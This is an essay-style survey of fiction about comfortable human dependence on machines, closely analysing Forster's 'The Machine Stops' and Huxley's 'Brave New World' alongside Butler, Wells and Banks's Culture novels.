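# Comfortable dependence on machines in fiction, from The Machine Stops to the Culture novels

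## What comfortable dependence means and where the theme began

In science fiction about comfortable dependence on machines, people have plenty of food, shelter, medicine and amusement, all supplied by a machine, a computer or a ruling order that none of them could run, repair or replace. Novelists have written about this since the nineteenth century, and film-makers have since joined them, mostly to warn against it. The main exception is Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, about an interstellar civilisation where artificial intelligences run nearly everything and the people live very well. Artificial intelligence researchers and executives now cite both kinds of story when they argue about where their work is heading.

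In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), a woman named Vashti lives alone in a six-sided underground room with an armchair, a reading-desk and buttons everywhere. When she wants a bath, she presses one and a basin of imitation marble rises out of the floor, already full and warm. Other buttons bring food, music, clothing and literature. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a civilisation formed by seven or eight humanoid species. Most of its people can change their mood without pressing a button, because they are born with altered glands that release drugs into the blood on command, with no side-effects or addiction.

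Vashti and the Culture citizen both get what they want immediately and for free, yet readers tend to pity her and envy the citizen. A writer for UnHerd, a British online magazine, sees "comprehensive decay" in Vashti's life. Readers are less united in envying the citizen. Alan Jacobs's *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, treats the Culture as a liberal utopia with dark places in it.

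Some of the difference comes from how the characters are described. Forster's narrator calls Vashti a lump of flesh with a face as white as a fungus before she has spoken a word, whereas the Culture citizen has a healthy body, better than ordinary intelligence and a life of three and a half to four centuries. If the descriptions were swapped, readers would probably pity Vashti a good deal less and the Culture citizen a good deal more. The worlds themselves also account for some of the difference. Vashti finds her bed too large but cannot have a smaller one, because beds are the same size all over the earth and changing them would mean vast alterations to the Machine. In the Culture, anyone may call a vote on any issue at any time.

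### The terms

Comfortable dependence is a condition in which people live well materially but rely on a system they could not run, repair or replace. The definition applies to a whole people rather than to each person. A driver who cannot repair her own car is not in this condition, because somebody in town can. The Culture seems to fit the definition about as fully as the society in "The Machine Stops" does. Banks wrote that humans are unnecessary for the running of the Culture's starships and have a status aboard "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". So the amount of dependence cannot explain why readers pity one life and envy the other.

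The caretaker system is whatever keeps the people in a story alive and comfortable. The term is broad because the stories differ on this point more than on any other. Forster's caretaker is a single worldwide Machine with no evident mind. In other stories it is a group of robots, a city's computer or a human government. In the Culture novels it is the Minds, artificial intelligences far beyond human ability, each of which runs a ship or a habitat.

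Enfeeblement is the loss of human skill, knowledge and initiative because machines do the work that once exercised them. It often accompanies dependence but is distinct from it. People might rely entirely on machines for food and still study, argue, climb mountains and govern themselves. Banks and Forster disagree about whether that combination could last.

An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or by a permanent bad state. The second kind matters most in these stories because it requires no deaths. Humanity living in cells like Vashti's, fed and warm but unable to become anything else, would qualify if that state were both bad and permanent. A reader can accept everything Forster imagined about the factual question of permanence and still dispute whether the state is bad, which is a question of value.

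### Two complaints

People who dislike the life in these stories may have either of two complaints. One, the breakdown complaint, is that dependence is bad because the caretaker system may fail or turn on people. Forster gives a small, rather comic example in "The Machine Stops", when tired people all over the world summon their beds one day and the beds do not come. Spare parts, a second Machine or a corps of trained engineers would largely answer this complaint. Someone with only this complaint would not object to a caretaker that was certain to work.

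The recurring objection to comfortable dependence is that it is bad even if the system caring for people never fails. In "The Machine Stops", Vashti's son Kuno makes this objection years before anything goes wrong with the Machine. He tells her that people have lost the sense of space, and that he recovered his own by walking up and down the railway platform outside his room until he was tired. He came to understand "near" as a place he could reach quickly on foot, and "far" as a place he could not, however fast the train.

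Writers tend to combine the fear that the machine will break down with the complaint that depending on it is bad even while it works. One reason is that a plot needs an event, and a collapse provides one while lasting contentment does not. Readers then take the collapse as a verdict on the life that came before it. At the end of Forster's story, Vashti and Kuno are dying in the wreck of their city because the Machine has broken down, but they weep chiefly for "the sin against the body", the centuries of wrong to muscle and nerve. Forster presents this complaint about their way of life when the breakdown has made it hardest to resist.

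A better reason to link the two complaints is that enfeeblement contributes to both. The skills whose loss Kuno mourns for their own sake are among those people would need if the system stopped. But the complaints are still distinct, because capable people can die when a machine fails, and feeble people can live out their lives under one that never does. A reader who comes away from Forster convinced that dependence is bad may not know which complaint they accepted, and the two call for different remedies.

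Banks, by contrast, made the caretakers competent and well-disposed, so the complaint about humans' standing gets little support from complaints about how well they are cared for. He still thought it had some force. People hate to feel exploited, he wrote, but they also hate to feel useless, and he granted that the Culture's humans would find a life of mere enjoyment slightly empty. His remedy was Contact, the Culture's service for dealing with other civilisations, whose good works let the people at home feel useful vicariously.

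### Butler and Wells

Both complaints are older than Forster. In *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler imagined a remote country whose people have destroyed most of their machines, and he set out their reasons in an invented treatise, "The Book of the Machines". The treatise was the oldest part of the novel. Butler recalled in a later preface that it began as an article, "Darwin among the Machines", which he wrote in the back country of New Zealand and published in a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, on 13 June 1863.

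The professor who writes the treatise reasons from evolution. Machines have developed faster than any animal, and people do the selecting, since they keep the better engine and scrap the worse. Anyone who refuses an improvement loses ground to those who accept it. The owners gradually become attendants. Miners dig coal for the engines, stokers feed them, and a growing share of the population spends its life on their upkeep. By then people could not live without the machines even if they wanted to. The professor does not expect cruelty, because the machines will depend on people to maintain them, and he thinks most people will accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing at a lower price. He concludes that the machines must go while people can still manage without them. His compatriots agree, and after arguing over the cutoff date they destroy every machine that has come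 into use in the previous 271 years.

It is uncertain how seriously to take this, since the professor is a figure in a satire and another Erewhonian author replies that a machine is only an extra limb kept outside the body. The lasting part of the treatise is its account of how people come to depend on machines. Nobody decides to hand anything over, and each step is small and convenient enough that a sensible person would have no particular reason to refuse it.

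Unlike the professor's attendants, the Eloi in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895) do no work that the traveller can recognise. He meets these small, pretty, childlike people in the year 802,701, when they eat fruit in crumbling palaces. They tire easily and soon lose interest in things. Weena, the one he befriends, has never seen a fire and does not know that writing exists.

The traveller's first theory is that safety made them this way. "Strength is the outcome of need", he reflects, and "security sets a premium on feebleness". He reasons that danger and want had once favoured people who were strong, clever and loyal to each other. After a united humanity conquered disease, hunger and war, strength brought no advantage and even became a handicap, since energetic people fretted without an outlet. Over countless generations, natural selection reduced body and mind to what an easy life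 required.

Then he discovers the Morlocks, pale creatures who tend machinery underground, and revises his theory. He now supposes that the Eloi descend from a leisured class and the Morlocks from the workers whom that class drove below. He revises it for the last time when he realizes that the Morlocks eat the Eloi, whose meat he had seen on their table. The Morlocks still make the Eloi's clothes, perhaps from an old habit of service.

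The first theory by itself is a standing complaint, because the traveller is dismayed even though nobody has attacked the Eloi and nothing has failed them. The discovery that the Morlocks eat the Eloi adds the breakdown complaint, in the form where the caretaker turns on the people in its care. Wells had joined the two fourteen years before Forster. He also hedged by having the traveller concede that his explanation may be quite wrong. The biology is a poor guide to any nearer future, because this kind of selection takes a very long time, and Wells allowed it some eight hundred thousand years. A writer who wants to warn about the next few centuries needs a faster way for comfort to make people feeble.

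### Six questions and six worlds

If dependence alone does not explain why one world repels and another attracts, the explanation must lie in the terms on which people depend. Six questions bring those terms out:

- Who decides?
- What can people still do?
- Do they know the truth about their situation?
- Did anyone alter them to like it?
- Can they leave it or reverse it?
- Is the caretaker system reliable, and does it mean well?

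The question about truth is whether contentment rests on knowledge or on a mistake. In "The Machine Stops", Vashti is certain that nothing can live on the surface of the earth, but her son claims to have met someone who lives there. Education in the Culture, by contrast, lasts a lifetime and is partly meant to remind comfortable people that others elsewhere are suffering and that their own ease took work to achieve.

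The question about alteration concerns conditioning, which means shaping people, before or after birth, so that they want the life they are given. Alteration alone does not settle much, since nearly everyone in the Culture has genetic changes, including a stronger immune system, sharper senses and the drug glands. What matters is whether the change expands what a person can do or limits the person to fit the system. In Forster's world, officials examine every infant and kill those who promise to be strong, reasoning that an athlete could never be happy in such a life. Strictly speaking, this is selection rather than conditioning, but it serves the same end of matching people to the life available instead of changing that life.

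Exit is a real possibility for a person or group to leave the caretaker system and live another way. Vashti's rulers can put a person out on the surface, a penalty they call Homelessness, but this means death, so it does not count as exit. A Culture citizen may go and live in another civilisation. According to Banks, anyone who does so loses the Culture's technology and is supervised by Contact, which makes sure that the newcomer does not start with too great an advantage. A few of these misfits find work with Special Circumstances, the part of Contact that does covert and dirty work. Groups have left too. When the Culture voted to go to war, a minority of ships and habitats declared itself neutral, and much of it never came back. Reversal requires more than exit, because one person can leave a system that humanity as a whole could no longer take back into its own hands.

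The last question has two halves because a caretaker can pass one and fail the other. Forster's Machine is not malicious, but it wears out. Wells's Morlocks keep the Eloi fed and clothed, but farm them for food. This question bears mainly on the breakdown complaint and the other five mainly on the standing complaint, though people who can still reverse the arrangement are also more likely to survive a failure.

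This report applies these questions to six fictional worlds. "The Machine Stops" appeared in the *Oxford and Cambridge Review* in November 1909 and shows humanity living in underground cells that one Machine supplies. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the caretaker is a World State that breeds and trains its citizens to be content. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots arrive to serve people and guard them from harm, and they do so without limit. Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956) is set in Diaspar, a far-future city that a computer keeps unchanged. In Andrew Stanton's Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008), the passengers of an automated starship have lived aboard for generations while rubbish covered the earth. Banks's Culture novels, from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), are about a civilisation that humans and Minds share, and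 they often follow people who have reasons to dislike it.

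## The Machine Stops and the loss of the ability to repair

Comfort makes people helpless far sooner in "The Machine Stops" than in Wells's *The Time Machine*, where it takes eight hundred thousand years. Forster's people lose knowledge more than intelligence, and a society can lose knowledge in a few generations. They can still lecture on music and follow an argument, but none of them understands the whole Machine. When it starts to go wrong, most of them soon get used to the faults.

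### Life in the cell

Vashti knows several thousand people but is almost never in the same room as any of them. She sees and hears them through a round plate she holds in her hands. She turns a switch to be alone, and when she turns it back three minutes later, the room fills with bells and voices asking what the new food is like and whether she has had any ideas lately. Everyone wants ideas, but she admits she has none of her own. She lectures on Australian music for ten minutes from her armchair, to an audience in other armchairs who hear and see her "fairly well".

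The plate on which Vashti sees her son Kuno does not carry nuances of expression, so when he breaks off mid-sentence she cannot be sure that he looks sad. She thinks the picture is good enough for practical purposes. Forster's narrator compares what is missing to the bloom on a grape, which the makers of artificial fruit leave out, and adds that people had long since accepted "good enough".

The only book in Vashti's room is the Book of the Machine, published by a Central Committee. It lists which button to press if she is hot, cold, dyspeptic or at a loss for a word. Under its rules, parents' duties end at the moment of birth. Vashti says she worships nothing, but at bedtime she glances round in case anyone is watching and kisses the Book three times.

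Kuno wants Vashti to visit him in person, on the other side of the world. At her first attempt she opens the wall of her room, sees the tunnel outside and shrinks back in terror. When she does go, almost everything about the journey disgusts her. On the gangway of the air-ship a man drops his Book. The floor of a room would lift it back to him, but the gangway can't. He feels the muscles of his arm to see how they have failed him and leaves the Book where it is. He may really be too weak to pick it up, but nobody else tries either, and Vashti treads on the pages as she boards.

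Later, sunlight comes through a faulty blind. Vashti stumbles away from it, and the attendant puts out a hand to steady her. People in this world no longer touch one another, and Vashti is so outraged that the attendant apologises for not having let her fall. Vashti looks down at the Himalayas, the Caucasus and Greece, finds no ideas in any of them and covers the window each time.

### Kuno's way out

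Kuno has been outside. Anyone may apply for a permit and a respirator to do this, and lecturers do so to collect material, but Kuno broke the rules by finding his own way out. After pacing the railway platforms, he reasoned that the men who built the city must have needed ventilation shafts, and he searched the tunnels until he found a gap in the tiles. He trained by holding his pillow at arm's length for minutes at a time. Then he climbed an old ladder in the dark and jumped for a handle on the metal stopper at the top. His weight turned the handle, and the air rushing out of the city blew him and the stopper onto the grass of Wessex.

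The outer air hurt Kuno, and he survived by lying in a hollow where the artificial air collected. At sunset he got high enough to see some low hills, which seemed to him alive. By then the Mending Apparatus, the part of the Machine that repairs all the others, had found the hole in the tunnel and closed it. It sent up long white worms that removed everything movable from the hollow, including Kuno. He says a woman came when he called for help, and a worm killed her by piercing her throat. Vashti concludes that he is mad.

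The Committee threatens Kuno with Homelessness but in the end only moves him to a room in the southern hemisphere. It had already refused to let him become a father. That refusal and the killing of strong infants give Forster's people a second way to become feeble quickly, because officials who choose who may live and breed can change a population much faster than natural selection can.

Kuno's speech to his mother is the story's fullest complaint about what the Machine does to people even when it works. He tells her the lecturers cannot see "that it is we that are dying". People made the Machine to do their will, he says, and can no longer make it do so. It has taken away their sense of space and of touch, blurred every human relation and paralysed their bodies and wills. Nothing is out of order when he says this, and the Mending Apparatus has just repaired a hole within hours and fetched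 back Kuno, who made it. He also says that the Machine would let people die if it could work without them, but this is a guess, since it still needs attendants.

### The collapse, step by step

Over the following years the authorities abolish respirators, which shuts people in, but few miss them. Some lecturers object that they can no longer visit their subjects, but give way on finding that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when they compile it from earlier lectures. One of the most advanced lecturers warns his audience against first-hand ideas and recommends getting ideas at tenth hand if possible. Seegert (2010), in *Technology and the Fleshly Interface in Forster's "The Machine Stops"*, describes the ban as a measure against further rebels like Kuno. Forster gives no such motive, and in the story the ban follows the opinion of advanced people, who already thought trips to the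 surface foolish and faintly improper.

Then religion returns, though everyone avoids the word. People describe the peace they feel when they handle the Book, and later editions of it contain prayers. One believer prays to the lifts and another to the Mending Apparatus. Anyone who rejects the minimum creed, "undenominational Mechanism", risks Homelessness. People who revere a machine are slow to suspect that it is wearing out. When Kuno later warns Vashti that the Machine is stopping, she tells a friend that the idea would be impious if it were not mad.

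The Central Committee announces both changes, but the narrator insists that it did not cause them and instead gave way to a pressure whose origin nobody knew. Butler's professor had described dependence growing in much the same way, by steps that nobody chose as a whole. In *Size*, an essay in the online science fiction magazine Strange Horizons, Matthew Cheney calls Forster's future a dystopia that people let happen. He thinks Forster's great insight was that constraint can come from what people think they want, without an evil leader imposing it.

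The loss of understanding that proves fatal attracts less notice than the new religion. Forster writes that year by year people served the Machine "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". The better a man knew his own duties, the less he understood his neighbour's. The people who had understood the whole Machine were dead. They had left full directions, and each of their successors had mastered a portion, but nobody could put the portions together, and nobody had to while the Mending Apparatus worked.

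The first fault Vashti notices is a gasping sigh in the music. She complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair shortly. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that it accepts no personal complaints and that she must go through the same committee. Her friend keeps hearing a jarring noise. After that, the artificial fruit goes mouldy, the bath water begins to stink and the poetry machine produces defective rhymes. People protest bitterly about each fault and then put up with it.

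When the beds fail in "The Machine Stops", people refuse to put up with it. Crowds blame a saboteur or a would-be king and call for his death. The Committee of the Mending Apparatus then calms them by confessing that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. The lecturer who had warned against first-hand ideas says that the Apparatus has treated everyone so well in the past that they should wait patiently for its recovery, and nobody asks who will mend it.

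The light dims and the air turns foul. People talk of a provisional dictatorship, and the authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with the workings of the central power station in France. This is the story's only attempt to relearn how the Machine works, and most people pray to their Books instead.

One day the whole communication system fails without warning. The hum that everyone has heard since birth stops too, and the silence kills many thousands outright. Vashti opens her door and sees people crawling on the platform, fighting over bells that no longer summon trains and screaming for respirators or Euthanasia. She shuts the door. When the light and air have nearly gone, she reaches the tunnel by accident and finds Kuno dying. They kiss, and an air-ship crashes through the city.

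In engineering terms, the Mending Apparatus is the Machine's single point of failure, because it repairs everything else and nothing else can repair it. Its long success makes this worse. Vashti is indignant about a sigh in a symphony because faults are always put right at once, so she and everyone else have had no practice in living with them or mending them. In a working Machine the sigh would hardly outlast the first complaint, so its persistence is early evidence that the Mending Apparatus is failing. Her son Kuno tells her that he knows the signs, though he does not say which ones, and she laughs at him.

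### Falling standards

People usually judge a service by its recent performance. If it declines slowly, their idea of normal declines with it, and the gap never grows wide enough to alarm them. Vashti eventually hears the sigh as part of the melody. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster’s ‘The Machine Stops’* (2021) connects this with the "good enough" of the opening pages, arguing that people who had accepted that standard for everything in their lives came to accept smelly bath water too.

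Forster adds details that make the process easier to believe. When Vashti asks whether others have complained, the Committee refuses to answer because the question is "unmechanical". Each person therefore knows about a few faults, and nobody outside the Committee knows how many there are. Her friend cannot tell whether the jarring noise is inside the wall or inside her own head. People also cannot compare the Machine's music or fruit with any other, since they get both only from the Machine. The critic Paul March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, reads the story as partly about people becoming less able to imagine any other way of living.

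People adapt to the Machine's failures until the beds fail, because, as the narrator drily puts it, they were not yet adaptable enough to do without sleep. Music, fruit and verse deteriorate first, when there might still be time to act, but people can learn to live with those losses. The failures they cannot get used to come last, after the only thing that could have repaired them has already broken.

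This connects the two complaints more closely than the plot does. Even someone who worries only about breakdown will want a warning system, and in Forster's world that system is the users' dissatisfaction, which a life of ease and reverence has worn away. The standing complaint is partly that people have lost the ability to judge their own condition, and that same ability helps protect them against breakdown.

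Not every society that depends on machines must decline this way. A published count of complaints would have shown the trend. Instruments that compared the air and light with a fixed specification would also have shown it, even after people had got used to the worse conditions. The Machine's builders had left full directions that could have served as that specification. Forster also rather forces the psychology. Vashti starts as a demanding customer who wants repairs "At once!", and in a population as irritable as hers, complaints might well have multiplied. He moves her from fury to acceptance with the words "Time passed" and a remark that human tissues had become subservient. The story illustrates a real danger, that standards fall during a slow decline, but it does not show how common this is.

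### If the Machine never stopped

Much of Forster's complaint against the Machine would remain even if it never broke down. If the story ended a few pages early, where he says that Vashti's life went peacefully forward and that the Machine hummed on for ever, it would lose the foul air and the power station in France. But officials would still kill strong infants and threaten Kuno with death for climbing a ladder. The woman who came to help him would still be dead, if he is telling the truth. Nearly everyone would still believe that only ferns and a little grass could live on the surface.

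Those charges are serious, but most of them are against a cruel government, and a government can be cruel without providing for its people. The reader has to set them aside too to find Forster's objection to dependence itself. If the Machine never failed, spared the infants and issued a respirator to anyone who asked, and Vashti stayed in her chair because she liked it there, Kuno's speech about space, touch and love would still apply to her.

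Vashti shows some signs of enjoying her life less than she believes. She is short-tempered, and when she reviews her day in bed, she finds scarcely any ideas in it. After an unsuccessful lecture she sometimes asks for Euthanasia, which the Machine refuses her because deaths may not exceed births. These signs hardly prove that comfort is the cause of her unhappiness, since people with active, busy lives can also take a bad lecture hard.

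If the Machine had kept running, Vashti would have believed for the rest of her life that her son was mad, and he would have gone on believing that she was half dead. Readers would have had to decide who was right without the plot showing them.

The ending also complicates the complaint about the breakdown. As he dies, Kuno tells Vashti that he has spoken to people on the surface and loved them, and that these people, the Homeless, are hiding in the mist and ferns until the civilisation below them stops. Vashti had earlier cited the bones of rebels around the exits as proof that nobody could live up there, though she admitted that a few of the victims had crawled away. If Kuno is right, leaving was always possible for some of the people the authorities meant to kill.

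The evidence for survivors is mostly Kuno's word. Strange Horizons adds that the narrator describes these events long afterwards, which suggests that literate people survived.

On that reading, the stoppage kills everyone underground but saves humanity, because life in the cells might otherwise have continued for good. Breakdown was probably not Forster's chief worry, since he made it the hopeful outcome. He leaves that hope uncertain. Vashti predicts that some fool will start the Machine again tomorrow. Kuno replies, without giving a reason, that humanity has learnt its lesson, though most of the people who might have learnt it are dying around him.

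### The reply to Wells

In the preface to a collection, Forster described the story as "a counterblast to one of the heavens of H.G. Wells". In another version of the remark, he called it a reaction to one of Wells's "earlier heavens". Neither version identifies the heaven, and commentators have proposed several. Glenn (2015), in *Radium Age 100 (39)*, names *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899), in which Londoners live in a many-tiered underground society joined by a vast rail network. The setting fits well, but Wells's sleeper wakes to an oligarchy and a revolt, so the word "heaven" better suits *A Modern Utopia* (1905), Wells's sketch of a well-run world state.

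Whichever of Wells's books Forster had in mind, his stated purpose supports reading the story as a complaint about life in the Machine even while it works. To answer a heaven, a writer has to show that it would be bad to live in even if it worked as promised. A breakdown shows only that somebody built it badly, and Wells could have replied that better engineers would prevent one. Wells was also not the simple optimist that the word "counterblast" suggests, since he had already imagined safety turning human beings into the Eloi.

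Seegert identifies aestheticism, the late nineteenth-century taste for experiencing the world through art, as a second target of the story. This helps explain why Forster devotes so much of a story about machinery to lectures and tenth-hand ideas. He sees Vashti's fault as partly that of a literary person, which she could have developed from books without the Machine.

### Is the story fair to Vashti?

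For much of the twentieth century, critics ignored the story or thought it minor. Alastair Benn's essay *Great Books*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, quotes K. W. Gransden, who in 1962 called it the longest and most tedious of Forster's stories, and Alan Wilde, who in 1965 found it too schematic and didactic. The story's reputation rose when readers recognised the internet in it, and again in 2020, when the BBC's Will Gompertz praised it as an astonishingly accurate description of life in lockdown.

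"The Machine Stops" correctly predicted video calls, but that does not show that a life conducted through them is bad, and the pandemic gave readers some reason to view the Machine more kindly. Perkowitz compares it to the web, online ordering and telemedicine, which help people endure enforced isolation, and points out that Vashti still feels connected to Kuno from across the world. Strange Horizons observes that people now keep up friendships over vast distances, including with people they have never met.

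Seegert makes the most searching criticism of this kind, asking why contact through flesh should rank above contact through a screen. Kuno believes he met the world directly on the surface, but he had prepared by attending a lecture on Wessex, and his report is full of Saxon kings and hills with muscles under their turf. Eyes and skin are also channels with limits. In Seegert's account, people call a channel direct once they are so used to it that they stop noticing it, and Vashti is as used to her plate as Kuno is to his feet. If a foot is a more authentic connection to the ground than a tyre, he asks, must the foot be bare, and do moccasins count? From a transhumanist point of view, which welcomes using technology to extend the body, the Machine has expanded Vashti's capacities.

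Forster biases the story against Vashti. Kuno objects that he sees only something like his mother in the plate, but Forster chose to make the plate unable to show expressions, and a better one would answer part of the objection. He gives Vashti thousands of friends but has them talk about almost nothing except ideas and food, and when one of them dies she does not much mind. Readers who have grieved for a friend they knew only by letter or on a screen may reasonably blame this coldness on Vashti and her upbringing rather than on communicating by machine. Her life also includes things that many people in 1909 would have envied, such as a doctor at any hour and music whenever she liked, but Forster gives these little credit.

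The criticism is weaker against another passage, in which Forster's narrator compares civilisation to a garment that was heavenly as long as people could take it off at will. Seegert replies that there was never a naked body underneath, because human beings lost their fur and claws partly as a result of having clothes and tools, and so have always relied on some equipment to stay alive. That rules out Kuno's dream of a humanity without technology. The narrator's test can still be useful, because it can be applied to one system at a time, to see whether people could manage without that system if they chose to. A person who has always worn shoes can still walk barefoot, even if the stones hurt, whereas Vashti could not have spent an afternoon on the grass once the respirators were gone.

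## Brave New World and the making of contented people

Ten World Controllers, not a machine, govern the planet in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), and they deliberately keep people at jobs that machines could do. People depend instead on a social order that manufactures its own members. A factory hand could no more run or replace that order than Vashti could rebuild the Machine. Officials stunted him before birth, whereas Forster's people lost their abilities through disuse.

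The World State never breaks down in the novel, so a reader who dislikes that society is left with the usual complaint about comfortable dependence. Huxley gives most of the good lines to Mustapha Mond, one of the Controllers, who answers that complaint at length.

Like Forster, Huxley set out to answer Wells. He recalled in a later essay that he had planned to parody Wells's optimistic *Men Like Gods*, but became so absorbed in the idea of a utopia in reverse that he forgot about Wells.

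### How the World State makes people

The story takes place in A.F. 632, counting from Henry Ford's first Model T. It opens in the Central London Hatchery, where the Director leads students along the production line. Technicians fertilise eggs in glass. An egg meant for the two upper castes, the Alphas and Betas, grows into one embryo. For the Gammas, Deltas and Epsilons, they X-ray the egg, chill it and dose it with alcohol, causing it to bud into as many as ninety-six identical embryos. The Director's voice almost trembles as he describes ninety-six twins working ninety-six identical machines. Each embryo then spends 267 days in a bottle on a conveyor, moving eight metres a day.

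On the way, staff fit the embryo to its future job. They give the lower castes less oxygen, which damages the brain first and then the skeleton. They expose future tropical workers to hard X-rays in cool tunnels to make them hate the cold. They half-starve future rocket engineers when the bottle is upright and feed them well when it is upside down, which makes them truly happy as adults only when standing on their heads. The Director says that all conditioning aims at "making people like their unescapable social destiny".

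After birth, or "decanting", conditioning continues in the nursery. Nurses put eight-month-old Deltas in front of roses and picture books, wait until they are happily playing, then set off sirens and electrify the floor. Two hundred repetitions give the children a lifelong hatred of books and flowers. The state wants to keep Deltas away from books because reading wastes time and might undo their conditioning. It makes them hate flowers for commercial reasons. An earlier policy had taught the lower castes to love nature so that they would pay for transport to the country, but once there they bought nothing. The state now teaches them to hate the country but love country sports, which require elaborate equipment.

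Sleep-teaching, which Huxley calls hypnopaedia, teaches attitudes that electric shocks are too crude to instil. It does not work for facts. In an early trial, a boy could recite that the Nile is the longest river in Africa, but could not say which river in Africa was the longest. Attitudes are easier because a child can absorb them without understanding. Beta children hear a whispered lesson 120 times a night, three nights a week, for thirty months. The voice says that Alphas have to work terribly hard and Gammas are stupid, so the child is lucky to be a Beta. The lesson discourages envy of the caste above and sympathy for those below.

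The Controllers try to keep strong feeling from building up in adults. Mond believes that emotion grows in the interval between wanting something and getting it, so the state shortens the interval. When he asks the students whether they have ever had to wait long for something, one admits that a girl once kept him waiting nearly four weeks, and that it was horrible. Promiscuity is a social duty, and Fanny scolds her friend Lenina Crowne, a young Hatchery worker, for having seen only one man in four months. People spend their evenings at the "feelies", films with sensations the audience can feel, and once a month they take a compulsory dose of adrenalin as a substitute for fear and rage.

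They also have soma, a drug that gives a pleasant escape from reality without a hangover. Workers get a ration after their shift and take more when something upsets them. When a crowd of Deltas riots, the police spray soma vapour over them and play a recorded voice asking why they are not being happy and good together. Two minutes later the rioters are in tears and kissing one another. In the Culture, by contrast, only the citizens themselves control their drug glands.

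Mond tells the students that the authorities adopted these methods after trying force. They machine-gunned eight hundred "Simple Lifers" at Golders Green and gassed two thousand lovers of culture at the British Museum before concluding that conditioning was slower but far surer. Margaret Atwood, in her *Introduction* to the novel, calls the result a "softer form of totalitarianism" than the one George Orwell imagined in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

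### Mond's argument

The argument comes in chapters 16 and 17, after the riot. John, known as the Savage, is the son of a World State woman stranded on a reservation in New Mexico, where he grew up among Indians and with a volume of Shakespeare. After his mother dies in a London hospital, he throws the staff's soma out of a window and shouts that they are free. The police take him to Mond with two discontented Alphas, Bernard Marx and Helmholtz Watson. Mond, who was once a good physicist, is friendly, quotes *The Tempest* and keeps a Bible in his safe.

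Pieced together from these chapters and from his earlier talk to the students, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Two thousand million people live on what the machines produce, and half of them would starve if the machines stopped.
2. Machines need steady workers, and workers stay steady only if they are content.
3. Great art, free science and religion either grow out of discontent or cause it.
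4. When the Controllers tried giving people freedom or more leisure, it made them miserable.
5. Anyone who cares about human survival and happiness should therefore give up art, science, religion and freedom.

Mond admits that the losses matter. He agrees that *Othello* is better than the feelies, but says that nobody could now write or understand such a play, because tragedy needs an unstable society. He calls science a public danger, since any discovery might upset the order that science made possible, and he compares what remains of it to a cookery book to which only the head cook may add recipes. He reads aloud from Cardinal Newman and the French philosopher Maine de Biran, who both thought that people turn to God as they lose their youth and prosperity. Mond thinks there probably is a God, but he reasons that people no longer have losses for religion to make up for, because medicine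 keeps them youthful until they die.

The claim about science is the most plausible part of the third premise, since inventions do upset settled ways of life. The claim about art is weaker, because many people with safe lives and happy marriages understand *Othello*.

Mond himself undermines the second premise. He says the Inventions Office has thousands of plans for labour-saving processes and the state could synthesise all its food. It keeps a third of the population on the land because farming takes longer than synthesising food. If machines could do so much of the work, survival would depend much less on contented workers. Mond says he holds the inventions back for the workers' sake, because leisure would be cruel to them. His case therefore depends largely on the fourth premise, which he supports with two experiments.

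### Cyprus and Ireland

In A.F. 473 the Controllers cleared Cyprus of its inhabitants and settled it with 22,000 specially prepared Alphas. They gave the settlers all the farm and factory equipment and left them to manage their own affairs. The Alphas worked the land badly, went on strike in every factory, ignored the laws and schemed to get or keep the better jobs. Within six years they were fighting a civil war. When 19,000 had died, the survivors unanimously asked the Controllers to take over again. Mond concludes that a population should be like an iceberg, with eight-ninths below the waterline.

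The experiment shows that people raised for privilege do badly when some of them have to do without it. Mond himself says that a man with Alpha conditioning would go mad doing an Epsilon's work. To show that free people cannot govern themselves, he would need settlers who had not been conditioned for a caste society. A second island with the usual mixture of castes but no Controllers would also have helped, because if it had collapsed too, a shortage of Epsilons could hardly have been the cause.

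In the other experiment, more than a century and a half before the story, the Controllers put all of Ireland on a four-hour working day. The lower castes normally work seven and a half hours, so this gave them three and a half more hours of leisure a day. According to Mond, the only results were unrest and a large increase in the use of soma, which people took to escape their free time.

Mond needs to show that leisure is bad for people like the Irish workers in any circumstances, but their case doesn't show this. They may well have been bored, because the state had made them for their jobs and given them little to do outside working hours except consume. Mond's colleagues can condition an engineer to be happy upside down, so they could presumably have conditioned the next generation of workers to enjoy more free time.

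The two experiments also leave out the most promising arrangement, a society of Alphas with labour-saving technology. The Alphas on Cyprus fought over who had to do the dull work, and the Inventions Office had plans for getting rid of such work, but Mond never says that anyone gave the Alphas those plans. Nobody in the room can check his account, since the state has suppressed history and Mond decides who may read what.

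Once a state has made people like this, suddenly freeing them could do great harm, and a well-meaning Controller who inherited the World State would find it hard to know where to start. Mond could still defend his caution on that narrower ground, but it would not justify making more Epsilons.

### The islands

Mond sends people who become too independent to live on islands. He tells Helmholtz that this punishment is really a reward, because the islands hold the most interesting men and women in the world. Helmholtz, who thinks a bad climate would help him write, accepts the Falklands. Bernard begs so wildly not to go to Iceland that servants have to carry him out and sedate him. Mond himself could once have gone to an island and carried on with his physics, but he chose to train as a Controller, and he rather regrets giving up the science.

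Mond's description of the islands does not fit easily with his account of Cyprus, where a society made up only of Alphas fell into civil war. The two exiles in the novel are both Alphas, and many of the other islanders probably are too, yet he mentions no civil wars among them.

The islands are also a real exit, which Forster's rulers never meant to provide, but a very limited one. The Controllers choose who goes. When the Savage asks to join his friends there, Mond refuses because he wants to continue the experiment of keeping him in London. An Epsilon will never ask, because the hatchery has removed the ability to imagine another life and the wish for one. Mond says that without so many islands, he supposes he would have to put the dissidents in the lethal chamber.

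### The Savage's reply

The Savage's best question to Mond is whether a man who spends his days in an armchair with chewing-gum and a girl has been degraded, and so punished as heavily as a villain in Shakespeare who bleeds to death. Mond asks what position the man has been degraded from. By the World State's standards he is a perfect citizen, and Mond says nobody can judge one game by the rules of another.

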